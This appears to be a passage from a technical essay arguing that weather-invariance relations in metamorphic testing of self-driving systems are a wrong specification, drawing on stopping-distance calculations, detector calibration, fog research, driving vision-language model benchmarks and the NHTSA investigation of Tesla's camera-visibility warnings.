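These rules all change driving in the same direction, but by different amounts. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, a car on a Chinese motorway may do at most 40 km/h. In Germany the fixed limit of 50 km/h doesn't yet apply, but drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, which limits them to about 65 km/h on a wet road by the formula above. France's 50-metre rule doesn't apply at that visibility either, so drivers there have only the general duty to slow down when visibility is poor. The European conference of transport ministers, CEMT, once tried to bring such rules closer together with a resolution on driving in bad weather, which recommended that member states consider speed limits with thresholds tied to visibility distance.

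Keeping to the legal limit isn't always enough. At the French motorway limits, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 131 metres in the dry, at 130 km/h, and about 150 metres in the wet, at 110 km/h. To stop within 131 metres in the wet, a car would have to slow to roughly 102 km/h. *Abaissement de la limite maximale de vitesse sur autoroute* (Jacquier-Laforge, 2022), a written parliamentary question, asked about lowering the motorway limit, and the interior ministry replied that the limits are maximums and that each driver has to adapt to the situation. The same applies to Germany's 50 km/h limit, which is already too fast on a wet road with 30 metres of visibility.

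Some rules change which manoeuvre is correct. In Germany, heavy lorries may not overtake when rain, fog or snow cuts visibility below 50 metres. A driver carrying marked dangerous goods in such visibility must rule out any danger to others and, if necessary, park at the nearest suitable place.

Driving too slowly can also be illegal. German drivers may not hold up traffic by driving slowly without good reason. France has a similar rule, and requires at least 80 km/h in the leftmost motorway lane when traffic is flowing and the weather is good. A driving model that slowed to a crawl in even light rain would satisfy a relation that requires speed to fall, but could still break the law.

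UN Regulation No. 157 states the same principle in more general terms for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's help. They must adapt their speed to the road and the environment, for example in bad weather. A system that kept the same speed whatever the weather would not comply.

### How people drive in fog

Research on fog gives testers several reasons to be careful about skipping these calculations and using recorded human speeds as the right answer.

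Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, proposed that fog makes drivers think they are going much more slowly than they are, which would explain why many drive too fast in fog even though they know they should slow down. For years this was a widely accepted explanation of crashes in fog.

Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, found the opposite when they simulated fog more realistically. In real fog, distant objects fade more than near ones because there are more water droplets between them and the driver. The earlier simulations reduced the contrast of everything equally, which Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, compares to looking through a fogged-up windscreen.

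In one experiment, Pretto and colleagues asked 12 experienced drivers which of two moving scenes seemed faster. In another, 10 other drivers learned to hold speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h in clear conditions, with a display that showed their speed whenever it was off target. They then tried to reach the same speeds without the display in different kinds of poor visibility. These included realistic fog and a uniform loss of contrast, which both reduced overall contrast by the same amount.

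| Visibility | Average speed driven |
|---|---|
| Clear | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform loss of contrast | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe uniform loss of contrast | 101.3 km/h |

The judgements in the first experiment matched these results. Scenes seemed to move faster than they did in realistic fog, and slower than they did when contrast was reduced uniformly. The researchers also made an artificial "anti-fog", which hid near objects more than distant ones, to check that the pattern of contrast was responsible. Drivers sped up from 67.9 to 104.4 km/h in the anti-fog.

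This is good evidence against the older explanation, since Pretto and colleagues reproduced the earlier effect and showed which feature of the images caused it. It is weaker evidence about how people choose their speed on a real road. The drivers were trying to hold a set speed, and the researchers left trees and other obstacles off the grass roadside so that thoughts of danger would not affect the results. The drivers slowed down because of an illusion. Slowing down was safer, but the illusion does not match the reduction in speed to the sight distance. In severe fog they drove about 17 per cent slower, which could be more than enough with 150 metres of view and far too little with 30.

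*Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980) reports that average speeds on the M4 motorway in Britain hardly changed until visibility had fallen a long way. The observations were made in daytime fogs with visibility down to 150 metres. By the stopping rule, much of this driving may have been correct. With 150 metres of visibility, the highest speed the rule allows on a wet road is about 110 km/h, close to the British motorway limit of 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). With 200 metres, a driver who keeps to the limit is below the highest speed allowed by the rule, provided that they can make out an unlit obstacle at that distance.

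Recorded speed can therefore be too high or too low, and an uneventful recording doesn't show that it was right. A person who drives at 90 km/h with 50 metres of view and meets nothing leaves a log that looks just like competent driving. The speed in a log also depends on that person's eyes, reaction time and tyres. An automated car may react faster, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, and cutting the reaction time t from 1 second to half a second raises the maximum safe speed on a wet road with 50 metres of view from 16.3 to 17.9 metres per second. A car whose radar detects obstacles farther away than a person can see in fog might safely go faster still, while one that relies on a camera behind a wet lens may need to go slower than a person would.

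Zhang and colleagues found that the fog in *DeepTest*'s images didn't thicken with distance. This fault matters more for speed than for steering, because an image with evenly reduced contrast resembles the condition in which people sped up in the fog experiments. Human responses to such images would therefore be a particularly poor guide to correct speed in real fog.

### When driverless cars stop for the weather

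Companies that run driverless taxis can respond to bad weather by taking the cars off the road. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams.

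One car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record, an online register of such incidents (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars before pausing the service at around 11 a.m.

Five days later, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service, this time before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area and came at the start of a week of storms forecast around Thanksgiving.

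Flooding is an extreme case for a test that compares a dry recording with an altered one. If a tester edits deep water into the road ahead, the recorded speed is plainly wrong and the correct speed may be zero. Stopping isn't always right, though, because a car that stops in the middle of a flooded junction blocks other traffic. Much of the correct response comes earlier, when the car takes another route or doesn't set out at all, and comparing two single frames would miss it. Waymo's pauses also concern floods and severe storms, so they are little guide to how much its cars slow down or widen their gaps in ordinary rain.

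### When no change is needed

In many wet or dark scenes, keeping the same speed is correct. For example, by the formula, a car crawling in a queue at 3 metres per second stops in 3.7 metres on a dry road and 4.1 metres on a wet one. With the braking values used earlier, the gap that RSS requires grows from 5.5 metres to 7.0. A driver already leaving 7 metres does not need to slow down or widen the gap, even if fog cuts the view to 50 metres.

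Light drizzle may also leave the correct speed unchanged when visibility is good. Suppose it lowers the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.6 and the driver can see 200 metres. The highest speed from which the driver can stop within that distance is still about 43 metres per second, or 155 km/h, far above the speed limit on most roads. In France, however, lower limits apply on fast roads as soon as rain begins, according to The Connexion's *Do French speed limits drop when it is raining?* A car doing 125 km/h on a motorway must then slow to 110, but one doing 105 can keep its speed.

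In France, rain doesn't change the fixed limits on slower roads, which are 50 km/h in towns and generally 80 km/h on ordinary two-way roads, according to Service-Public. Drivers must still slow down if the road may be slippery or they can't see well. A driver doing 35 km/h in town, with a clear view and plenty of room, could reasonably continue at 35 when it starts to rain.

Darkness likewise makes little difference on a well-lit street, where the lamps show more of the road than the car needs to stop. A van parked across a field from the road may hide a pedestrian, but not one who could reach the car's path before the car has passed. In each of these cases, a relation that required a lower speed would flag correct driving as an error, just as one that required the same speed does in thick fog. Whether a scene calls for slower driving depends on how the car's speed, gap and surroundings compare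 with the distance it needs to stop, which a test labelled only "rain" or "fog" does not specify.

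## When a worse image calls for lower confidence

A car needs some measure of how well it can detect its surroundings to slow down at the right moment in fog. In many driving systems, the closest measure is the confidence score that the perception module assigns to each object it detects. Fog, spray or a dirty lens weakens the evidence in the image, so a correct module should often assign lower scores. A test that requires the scores to stay the same counts this as an error.

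### Class, confidence and decision

Tests often merge an object's class, the confidence in that class, and the driving decision, though each can change separately. Suppose the camera picks up a tall, narrow shape at the roadside, and the perception module classifies it as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.85. A later part of the system decides whether to keep driving as before. When rain blurs the shape, the class might stay "pedestrian" while the confidence drops to 0.6, and the car might slow down at either confidence.

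A confidence score is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the detections given 80 per cent confidence should be right. The expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. To compute it, a tester groups detections with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

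Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a confidence of 0.8 in clear weather, and 80 of them are real objects. In fog it gives another 100 the same confidence, but only 50 are real. The calibration error is zero in clear weather and 0.3 in fog. The detector would pass an invariance test on confidence, because the score is 0.8 both times. If engineers corrected its confidence in fog to 0.5, the detector would fail the test.

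### How much a foggy image can show

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how far the confidence should move. Let q be the chance that a pedestrian is there before anyone looks at the image (the prior), and let L be how many times likelier the image is if a pedestrian is there than if not. The chance after looking is

p = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

Suppose the prior probability of a pedestrian is 0.1. A clear image that is 50 times more likely with a pedestrian there than without one raises that probability, p, to 5/5.9, or 0.85. A foggy image that is only 5 times more likely raises p to 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. The best guess changes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", and confidence in the best guess drops from 85 to 64 per cent.

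| Image | Chance of a pedestrian, prior 0.1 | Chance of a pedestrian, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (L = 50) | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Foggy (L = 5) | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Useless (L = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the prior is 0.5, as it might be outside a school at closing time, the best guess is the same in the clear and foggy images, and only the confidence falls. Whether the predicted class should stay the same therefore depends on the place as well as the fog.

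The decision may stay the same even when the predicted class changes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor and Picón, 2026) uses a rule that keeps a detection if its calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the designers will accept to avoid one missed object. If λ is 9, the threshold is 0.1, and the car should allow for a pedestrian at both the clear image's 0.85 and the worse image's 0.36. If λ is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and only the clear image passes it. With the higher λ, a system can correctly judge that there is probably no pedestrian and still slow down in case there is one.

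### When the detector finds nothing

A pedestrian can also be more probable given a foggy image than given a clear one. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 50 per cent in fog, and never reports one who isn't there. The prior is again 0.1. If the detector finds nothing, the chance that a pedestrian is there is 0.6 per cent in clear air and 5.3 per cent in fog. For the space behind a parked van, where the detector can't find anyone, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

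A worse image is weaker evidence, so it should generally leave the estimated probability of a pedestrian closer to the prior. The probability should fall if the clear image showed a pedestrian and rise if the clear image showed an empty road. A relation that required the probability to fall whenever fog was added would therefore be wrong too. The prior can also change with the weather, since fewer people may be out walking in heavy rain.

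A detector's output is usually a list of objects, and an empty list looks the same whether the road was in plain view or a van hid half of it. A planner that needs to slow down near hidden areas can't get their locations from the list. It needs another output, such as a map of the areas the sensors can't see.

Some tests require the detector to find the same set of objects before and after the change. This becomes a false requirement once fog hides one of them. In the standard physical model of fog, an object's contrast against the background falls to

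e^(−3.912 z/V)

of its clear-air value, where z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. A pedestrian 80 metres away in fog with 50 metres of visibility keeps about 0.2 per cent of their contrast. That is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image with 256 levels, so the pedestrian is no longer in the picture. A system with radar or a memory of earlier frames could still report them correctly. A detector that works from this one image could only guess.

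The same limit applies to *TigAug*'s requirement that traffic-light detections stay consistent when the weather changes. A red light stays red in thick fog, but the camera may not capture it.

### Lowering the target during training

Engineers often build the same assumption into training. They make extra training images by shifting, cropping or recolouring existing ones, and keep the original labels at full confidence. This trains the network to give a lorry that is mostly cropped out the same confidence as a whole one.

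Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, lowered the target instead as a crop removed more of the image. Their formula is

p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)ᵏ,

where p is the confidence that the network should learn to give the true class, v is the fraction of the image still visible, p_min is the chance of a correct blind guess, and k sets the shape of the curve. They settled on k = 2. With 100 classes, p_min is 0.01, so the target is 1 for a whole image, 0.75 for one that is half visible, 0.44 for a quarter and 0.01 when nothing is left. The curve resembles results from human vision research, in which people recognised objects well until about half of the object was hidden and then got rapidly worse.

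The researchers trained a standard network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday pictures in 100 classes.

| Training method | Test pictures wrong |
|---|---|
| Mild crops, full-strength labels | 20.80% |
| Severe crops, full-strength labels | About 23.0% |
| Label smoothing (the same reduction for every picture) | 19.47% |
| Soft Augmentation | 18.31% |

The mild crops left at least 77 per cent of each picture visible. The Soft Augmentation figure comes from a version that also gave badly cropped pictures less weight in training. The method raised accuracy on heavily hidden objects by up to four times. It cut the expected calibration error by more than half when combined with another augmentation method.

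The network became both more accurate and better calibrated, which suggests that training for lower confidence need not reduce accuracy. But the experiments used crops rather than weather, and the formula doesn't transfer directly to driving. Fog removes distant objects first and leaves the frame whole, so a fog version would need to account for distance. Liu and colleagues also assume that one curve suits every image, but hiding a pedestrian's head and shoulders may lose more information than hiding the same share of a lorry.

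### Calibration in bad weather

Some object detectors for driving are much better calibrated in bad weather than others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured calibration error in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, and at night. DETR's error was 0.44 in clear weather, 0.58 at night and above 0.53 in all the bad conditions. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Detectors in the YOLO family had low error in all conditions.

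The YOLO result suggests that detectors' confidence can stay calibrated as the weather worsens. But a calibration error calculated from reported detections leaves out the objects a detector misses, so the result doesn't show that these detectors detect objects reliably in fog.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, studied how thick fog must be before confidence falls. They tested five small vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They used the formula above to add fog to 1,000 photographs containing vehicles or outdoor objects, with visibility ranging from 250 metres down to 1.95 metres. They then drew a red box around one object, so that the fog did not obscure the box, and asked the model to choose from four options what was in it.

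As visibility decreased, accuracy fell from near its clear-image level to chance (25 per cent) within a narrow range, with the halfway point at 12 to 16 metres. At 1.95 metres, four of the five models did no better than chance, but their average confidence, measured by the probabilities they assigned to the options, was still 68 to 84 per cent. When asked to state their confidence, they gave averages of 61 to 100 per cent. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, but its confidence fell with its accuracy.

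The models did much better when Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". As visibility worsened, they began choosing it slightly before their accuracy collapsed. When the extra option was "I don't know", one model switched too late. These models evidently had some information about the poor image, but the confidence scores of four of them didn't reflect it.

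Fauzan and Surya also calculated that a widely used set of five fog levels for testing image models corresponds to visibility of only 55 to 110 metres. Accuracy in those tests stayed within 5 percentage points of its clear-image value. A tester who used only these levels might conclude that confidence does not need to change in fog.

The visibility at which this failure begins also depends on distance. Half of the photographs had a typical scene depth under about 14 metres. By the fog formula, an object six times as far away fades by the same amount when visibility is also six times as great. On a fast road, where a car needs to recognise things 80 metres away, the same failure could therefore begin at a visibility of roughly 70 to 95 metres. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from small general-purpose models, and because Fauzan and Surya had to estimate the depths in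 their photographs.

### The same answer without an image

Some driving systems use vision-language models to describe the scene or suggest what to do. With these models, the most worrying result is often that the output does not change when the image gets worse. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench to test whether such models use the image at all. They asked 12 models questions about road scenes, first with normal images, then with images degraded in 15 ways, including by fog, rain, snow, darkness and camera failure, and finally with solid black images.

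The table shows how often seven of the models correctly answered three-option questions about how objects are moving. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Model | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
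| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the models did about as well without an image as with one. People scored 93.3 per cent on normal images, and their accuracy dropped clearly when the images were damaged. The models could partly guess the answers from the wording, because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame. A car on the left of the front camera's view is more likely to be doing some things than others.

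The first four models would pass an invariance test, but the last three, whose answers did depend on the image, would fail. When Xie and colleagues also named the damage in the question, for example by mentioning that it was a snowy day, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points in snow and 9 in fog, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 32 points in snow. Some of the new answers were refusals that cited poor image quality. Refusals lower a model's accuracy score, but they may be the best answer available when the scene is badly degraded.

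A model can also recognise bad weather without adjusting its answers about driving. When asked, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 correctly named the type of weather damage to an image about 70 per cent of the time, but LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "Going ahead" to questions about driving whatever the damage.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, found similar problems in six open models, some of them newer. They made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear daytime scenes and asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models' answers changed too little with the weather. Some also heavily favoured one answer. Across all the weather questions, Moondream was right 76 per cent of the time when the correct answer was yes and 46.5 per cent when it was no. SmolVLM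 had the opposite bias, with 44 and 86 per cent respectively.

A raw count of changed answers can also mislead, because a model that answers at random changes its answers often. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) describes a model that looked responsive to images on the usual tests but repeated its answer only 21 per cent of the time when shown the same image again. Another model in the study chose STOP for every blank frame, every frame of random noise and every prompt without an image (144 of each), and SLOW for 142 of 144 real frames. Stopping is a cautious response to a missing image, but a car that almost always chose SLOW on real roads would not be very useful.

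At least some driving models, however, do respond to what is in the image. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested models that produce both a written explanation and a path for the car. When the researchers edited an object out of the image, the new explanation stopped mentioning it, although the new path did not always match the new explanation. Removing a whole object is also a cleaner change than hiding it gradually in fog.

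These results make stable outputs hard to interpret. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that driving systems built on vision-language models held up better than other systems under most kinds of sensor damage, though still not well enough. This could reflect better vision or less reliance on the image. Measuring confidence would help distinguish the two, but *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that robustness tests for these models have largely not explored calibration and uncertainty.

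### Broken relations as a warning

An invariance relation can be used to measure uncertainty. *MarMot*, the monitoring system from Ayerdi and colleagues, does this while the vehicle is moving. It makes an altered copy of each camera frame and runs the steering network on both. The copy may be slightly darker, higher in contrast, noisier, slightly blurred or mirrored. Only the output for the original frame steers the car.

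The uncertainty score is the absolute difference between the steering angle the relation predicts for the copy and the angle the network gives. For a blurred copy, the relation predicts the same angle as for the real frame, so if the network steers 4 degrees on the real frame, the score is 0.3 if it steers 4.3 on the copy and 5 if it steers 9. The monitor combines the scores of recent frames, with less weight on older ones, so a single odd frame is less likely to trigger a warning. It raises a warning when the combined score passes a limit, which the researchers set in proportion to the highest score on the training data. The car could then slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

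*MarMot* avoids the main problem with weather invariance, which is the assumption that a car should drive in fog as it would in sunshine. It compares a foggy frame with a slightly blurred copy of itself, so it assumes only that a tiny further change shouldn't matter much. It treats a failure as a sign of trouble rather than proof of an error.

Although *MarMot* missed many outside disturbances such as fog, Ayerdi and colleagues report that it matched or beat three other kinds of monitor, and each relation needs only one extra run of the network. But consistency is an incomplete measure of confidence. A network that ignores the camera and always steers straight ahead gives a steering angle of zero for every copy of an image, including mirrored ones, so its uncertainty score is always zero. *MarMot* would therefore miss the fault that DriveBench found in the language models.

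### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a failure of this kind on public roads, in cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. The investigation began in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

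FSD includes a system meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver, and the alleged defect is that it fails to do so. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this sort, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024 and, by its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

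On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The regulator asked which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise. It also asked what level of confidence triggers each alert, and why in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla must also say whether certain public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

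NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla more time, until 23 September, to answer eight of the questions, including the one about confidence levels.

In its letter, the regulator defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear. It notes that wipers and headlights can deal with some rain and darkness, so it does not expect a warning in every shower. It is concerned about cars that keep driving without a timely warning when visibility is too poor for their cameras. If a tester added glare to a recorded scene and required the system's alerts to stay the same, a car with the alleged defect would pass.

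### Missed objects and needless braking

Lower confidence can also be dangerous, because many systems discard detections below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system discards the pedestrian detected at 0.36 in the foggy image, and the planner gets no indication that a pedestrian might be there. An engineer might therefore prefer a detector that stays confident in fog, even if it is badly calibrated.

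Taylor and Picón show that the threshold can change instead. They left the detector as it was and aimed to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects. A single threshold for all weather missed more than that in fog, but separate thresholds for each kind of weather met the target in every weather group of one dataset. They also produced many false alarms in some conditions. Across two datasets, the detector reported between 1.6 and 117 nonexistent objects per image. No car could brake for all of those, so in the worst conditions the designers have to accept more missed objects, improve the sensors or have the car stop driving.

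The harm from needless braking is less clear. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, and a driver who gets constant false warnings may stop paying attention to them. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led the system to miss more real hazards. On the same day, the agency closed a separate investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard demonstrated, according to Reuters (*U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is weak evidence about fog, since cars can brake unexpectedly for many reasons, but it suggests that needless braking is sometimes tolerable.

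A car also has milder options than hard braking. If it slows gently when the chance of a pedestrian is 0.36, it has time to collect more images, and it will see the spot through less fog as it gets closer. A second image, independent of the first and also 5 times as likely with a pedestrian there as without one, would raise the chance from 0.36 to 0.74, and a third would raise it to 0.93. Successive frames through the same fog are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller and slower.

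## The argument that blanket invariance is a wrong specification

Because rain, fog and blocked views often change the right speed, gap and level of confidence, blanket invariance seems to specify the wrong behaviour. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A metamorphic relation must hold of every correct driver.
2. Blanket invariance requires every output to be the same before and after the transformation, in every scene.
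3. For some scenes and some outputs, a correct driver's output changes.
4. So blanket invariance is not a valid metamorphic relation for those scenes and outputs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of blanket invariance has to reject one of them.

Premise 3 could mean that some correct drivers change their output, or that all of them do. Either reading is enough for the conclusion, but the consequences for the test differ. On the road from the stopping calculations, the highest safe speed falls from 25 metres per second in the dry to 19.9 in the wet. A driver who does 18 in both conditions and a driver who slows from 25 to 19.9 are both correct, but an exact test passes only the first. If a model does 25 in the dry, however, any correct driver in its place would slow down in the wet, so the model can pass an exact test only by driving too fast in the wet.

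Following distance shows the same difference. In the rain, a correct driver can either drop back or slow down with the traffic. A relation that requires constant speed flags the driver who slows down, and one that requires a constant gap flags the driver who drops back. If the car started at the minimum gap, a relation that requires both to stay constant flags every correct driver.

### Violations as prompts for inspection

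Premise 1 is nearly a definition. In *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*, Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw the usual conclusion that a system is faulty if it violates a relation. Their example is a network whose steering changes a lot when a tester turns a sunny scene snowy.

A defender can reply that testers don't need anything so strict and could treat a violation as a reason to look more closely, much as Ao and Pan called such cases merely "suspicious". *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, describes such a method, called metamorphic exploration. A user states a relation as a hypothesis about a system and learns something whether or not it holds.

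In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a student expects Google to list the same top American inventors whether she searches in English or in Chinese. The Chinese search puts Thomas Edison first, while the English one leaves him out of the top five. She learns that the language matters, and she can choose between the lists or combine them. Another user might have expected the lists to differ, because people searching in Chinese may be interested in different inventors. Zhou and colleagues consider neither relation valid or invalid when the goal is exploration. For testing, they require the tester to make sure that a relation is valid, and they admit that this can be hard to prove.

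A same-speed relation is a sensible tool for exploration. An engineer who doesn't know how a model reacts to fog could start from the hypothesis that its speed stays the same and look at the scenes where it doesn't. But someone then has to decide what caused each violation. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) points out that a violation can come from a fault in the program or from a relation that doesn't fit the input, and that people currently tell the two apart entirely by hand.

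They tried to reduce this work by searching test logs for patterns in the inputs that break a relation. They tested a small calculator on 100 random pairs of digits. One relation required the result to increase when both numbers were multiplied by a constant greater than 1. Addition broke it in the 1 per cent of cases where both numbers were zero. Another required the result to stay the same when a constant was added to both numbers. Addition broke it every time, so they concluded that it didn't apply to addition.

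The same search might show that violations of a same-speed relation cluster in thick fog at high speed. That would be a useful hint, but a poor network could well fail in those scenes too. The researchers could interpret the calculator's results because they already knew how addition works. In driving, the log would look the same whether the network failed on every foggy frame or the relation was wrong for fog.

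A more serious limit of inspection is that reviewers see only the pairs that the test flags. They can clear a model that correctly slowed down on the wet road, but they won't see one that stayed at 25 metres per second, because the test passes it. Treating violations as prompts for inspection therefore helps reviewers dismiss false alarms but not find the faults that the test misses.

Counting violations as faults can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 wet-road pairs, and the car needs to slow down in 300 of them. One model slows correctly in all 300 but also brakes for no reason in 20 others. A second model drives the same on wet and dry roads. Counting violations gives the first model 320 faults and the second none, but the true numbers are 20 and 300.

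### What a model learns from the relation

The consequences are worse if engineers train a model to satisfy a false relation. In *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) proposed using metamorphic relations in training, arguing that adding more samples often fails to make a network good enough. Their proposal depends on the relations being true.

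Tian and colleagues had already tried a simple version in *DeepTest*. They added rain and fog to images from one Udacity recording and kept the human driver's steering angle as the target. They then retrained the Epoch network on its original training data plus a random 66 per cent of the altered images, and tested it on the other 34 per cent and on the unaltered versions of those images.

| Mean squared error | Unaltered images | Rain added | Fog added |
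|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The error fell by 44 per cent in fog and 46 per cent in rain, and the network got no worse on clear images. This is encouraging for steering, but the true improvement is probably smaller, because successive frames of a recording look almost the same and a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set. The retrained network also did better in painted rain than on the clear originals, which suggests it had partly learned this particular set of pictures.

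The same recipe would teach a speed model the wrong lesson. The tester paints fog onto a frame from a clear day, keeps the recorded speed of 25 metres per second as the target, and retrains. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average target for images that look alike. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 real foggy frames, in which people drove at 16 metres per second, and 9,000 painted ones with a target of 25. For a foggy image, the best output by this measure is

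0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 25 = 24.1 metres per second.

By the stopping rule, a car at that speed on a wet road needs about 98 metres to stop. If visibility in the fog is 50 metres, the highest safe speed is 16.3 metres per second. The model had learned roughly the right speed from the real frames, but the painted frames overrode what it had learned.

A results table would not show the problem. If the tester measured the retrained model on more painted frames with the same kind of target, its error in fog would fall, just as Epoch's did. For steering, the drop in error was probably a real improvement, because the human's angle was still about right in fog. The procedure would not distinguish that case from the speed model's.

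### Whether a tolerance is enough

Hardly anyone requires exactly equal outputs, so a defender can say that premise 2 describes a test nobody runs. For example, *DeepTest* and *DeepRoad* both allowed some change in steering.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) takes a similar approach. The researchers sort changes in a detector's confidence and reported positions into minor, small, moderate and large, and count only moderate and large changes as violations. They recommend that experts set the limits to suit the application, with stricter limits where safety is at stake.

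A tolerance works well when correct outputs scatter around a fixed right answer, but not when the right answer changes. Suppose again that the safe speed falls from 25 metres per second to 19.9, and the test allows the new speed to differ from the old one by a fixed amount in either direction.

| Speed on the wet road | Safe? | Band of ±2 m/s | Band of ±6 m/s | Band of ±10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
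| 28 m/s | No | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 25 m/s | No | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 22 m/s | No | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 19.9 m/s | Yes | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 16 m/s | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |

Any band narrower than ±5.1 metres per second flags the driver who slows from 25 to 19.9. The model that stays at 25 passes at every width because its output hasn't changed. At ±6, a model that speeds up to 28 in the rain passes, while a cautious one that slows to 16 fails. No width separates safe speeds from unsafe ones, because every band includes the original speed, which is unsafe in the rain. Narrowing the band for safety, though reasonable for most relations, would flag more of the careful drivers here.

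The formula in *DeepTest* has a further problem if a tester applies it to speed. Its tolerance depends on the model's own average error on clear images, so a less accurate model gets a wider tolerance. With λ = 5, a speed model whose typical error is 3 metres per second may differ from the recorded speed by up to 6.7. A model with half that error may differ by only 3.4. If both slow from 25 to 19.9 on the wet road, the test passes the less accurate model and flags the more accurate one.

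Tolerances can hide strange behaviour in steering as well. Luu and colleagues added a car to the road ahead of Autumn, one of the Udacity networks, and accepted any change in its steering output below 0.12. The output was 0.02, slightly to the left, both on the empty road and with a red car ahead. With a blue car of the same size in the same place, it was −0.09, to the right. Both altered pictures pass the comparison with the empty road, even though changing the car from red to blue switched the steering from left to right. Luu and colleagues found this only by comparing the two altered pictures with each other.

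A tester could instead move the band from around 25 to around 19.9. That would be a much better test, but it would no longer be an invariance relation, and the tester would need a way to calculate the 19.9.

### Painted rain on a dry road

A better objection to premise 3 accepts that drivers should slow down on wet roads but denies that the test involves one. The tester painted streaks on a recording of a dry road, which changed the image but not the scene. The person who drove the road at 25 metres per second was right to do so, and 25 is still the right answer because the road's grip has not changed.

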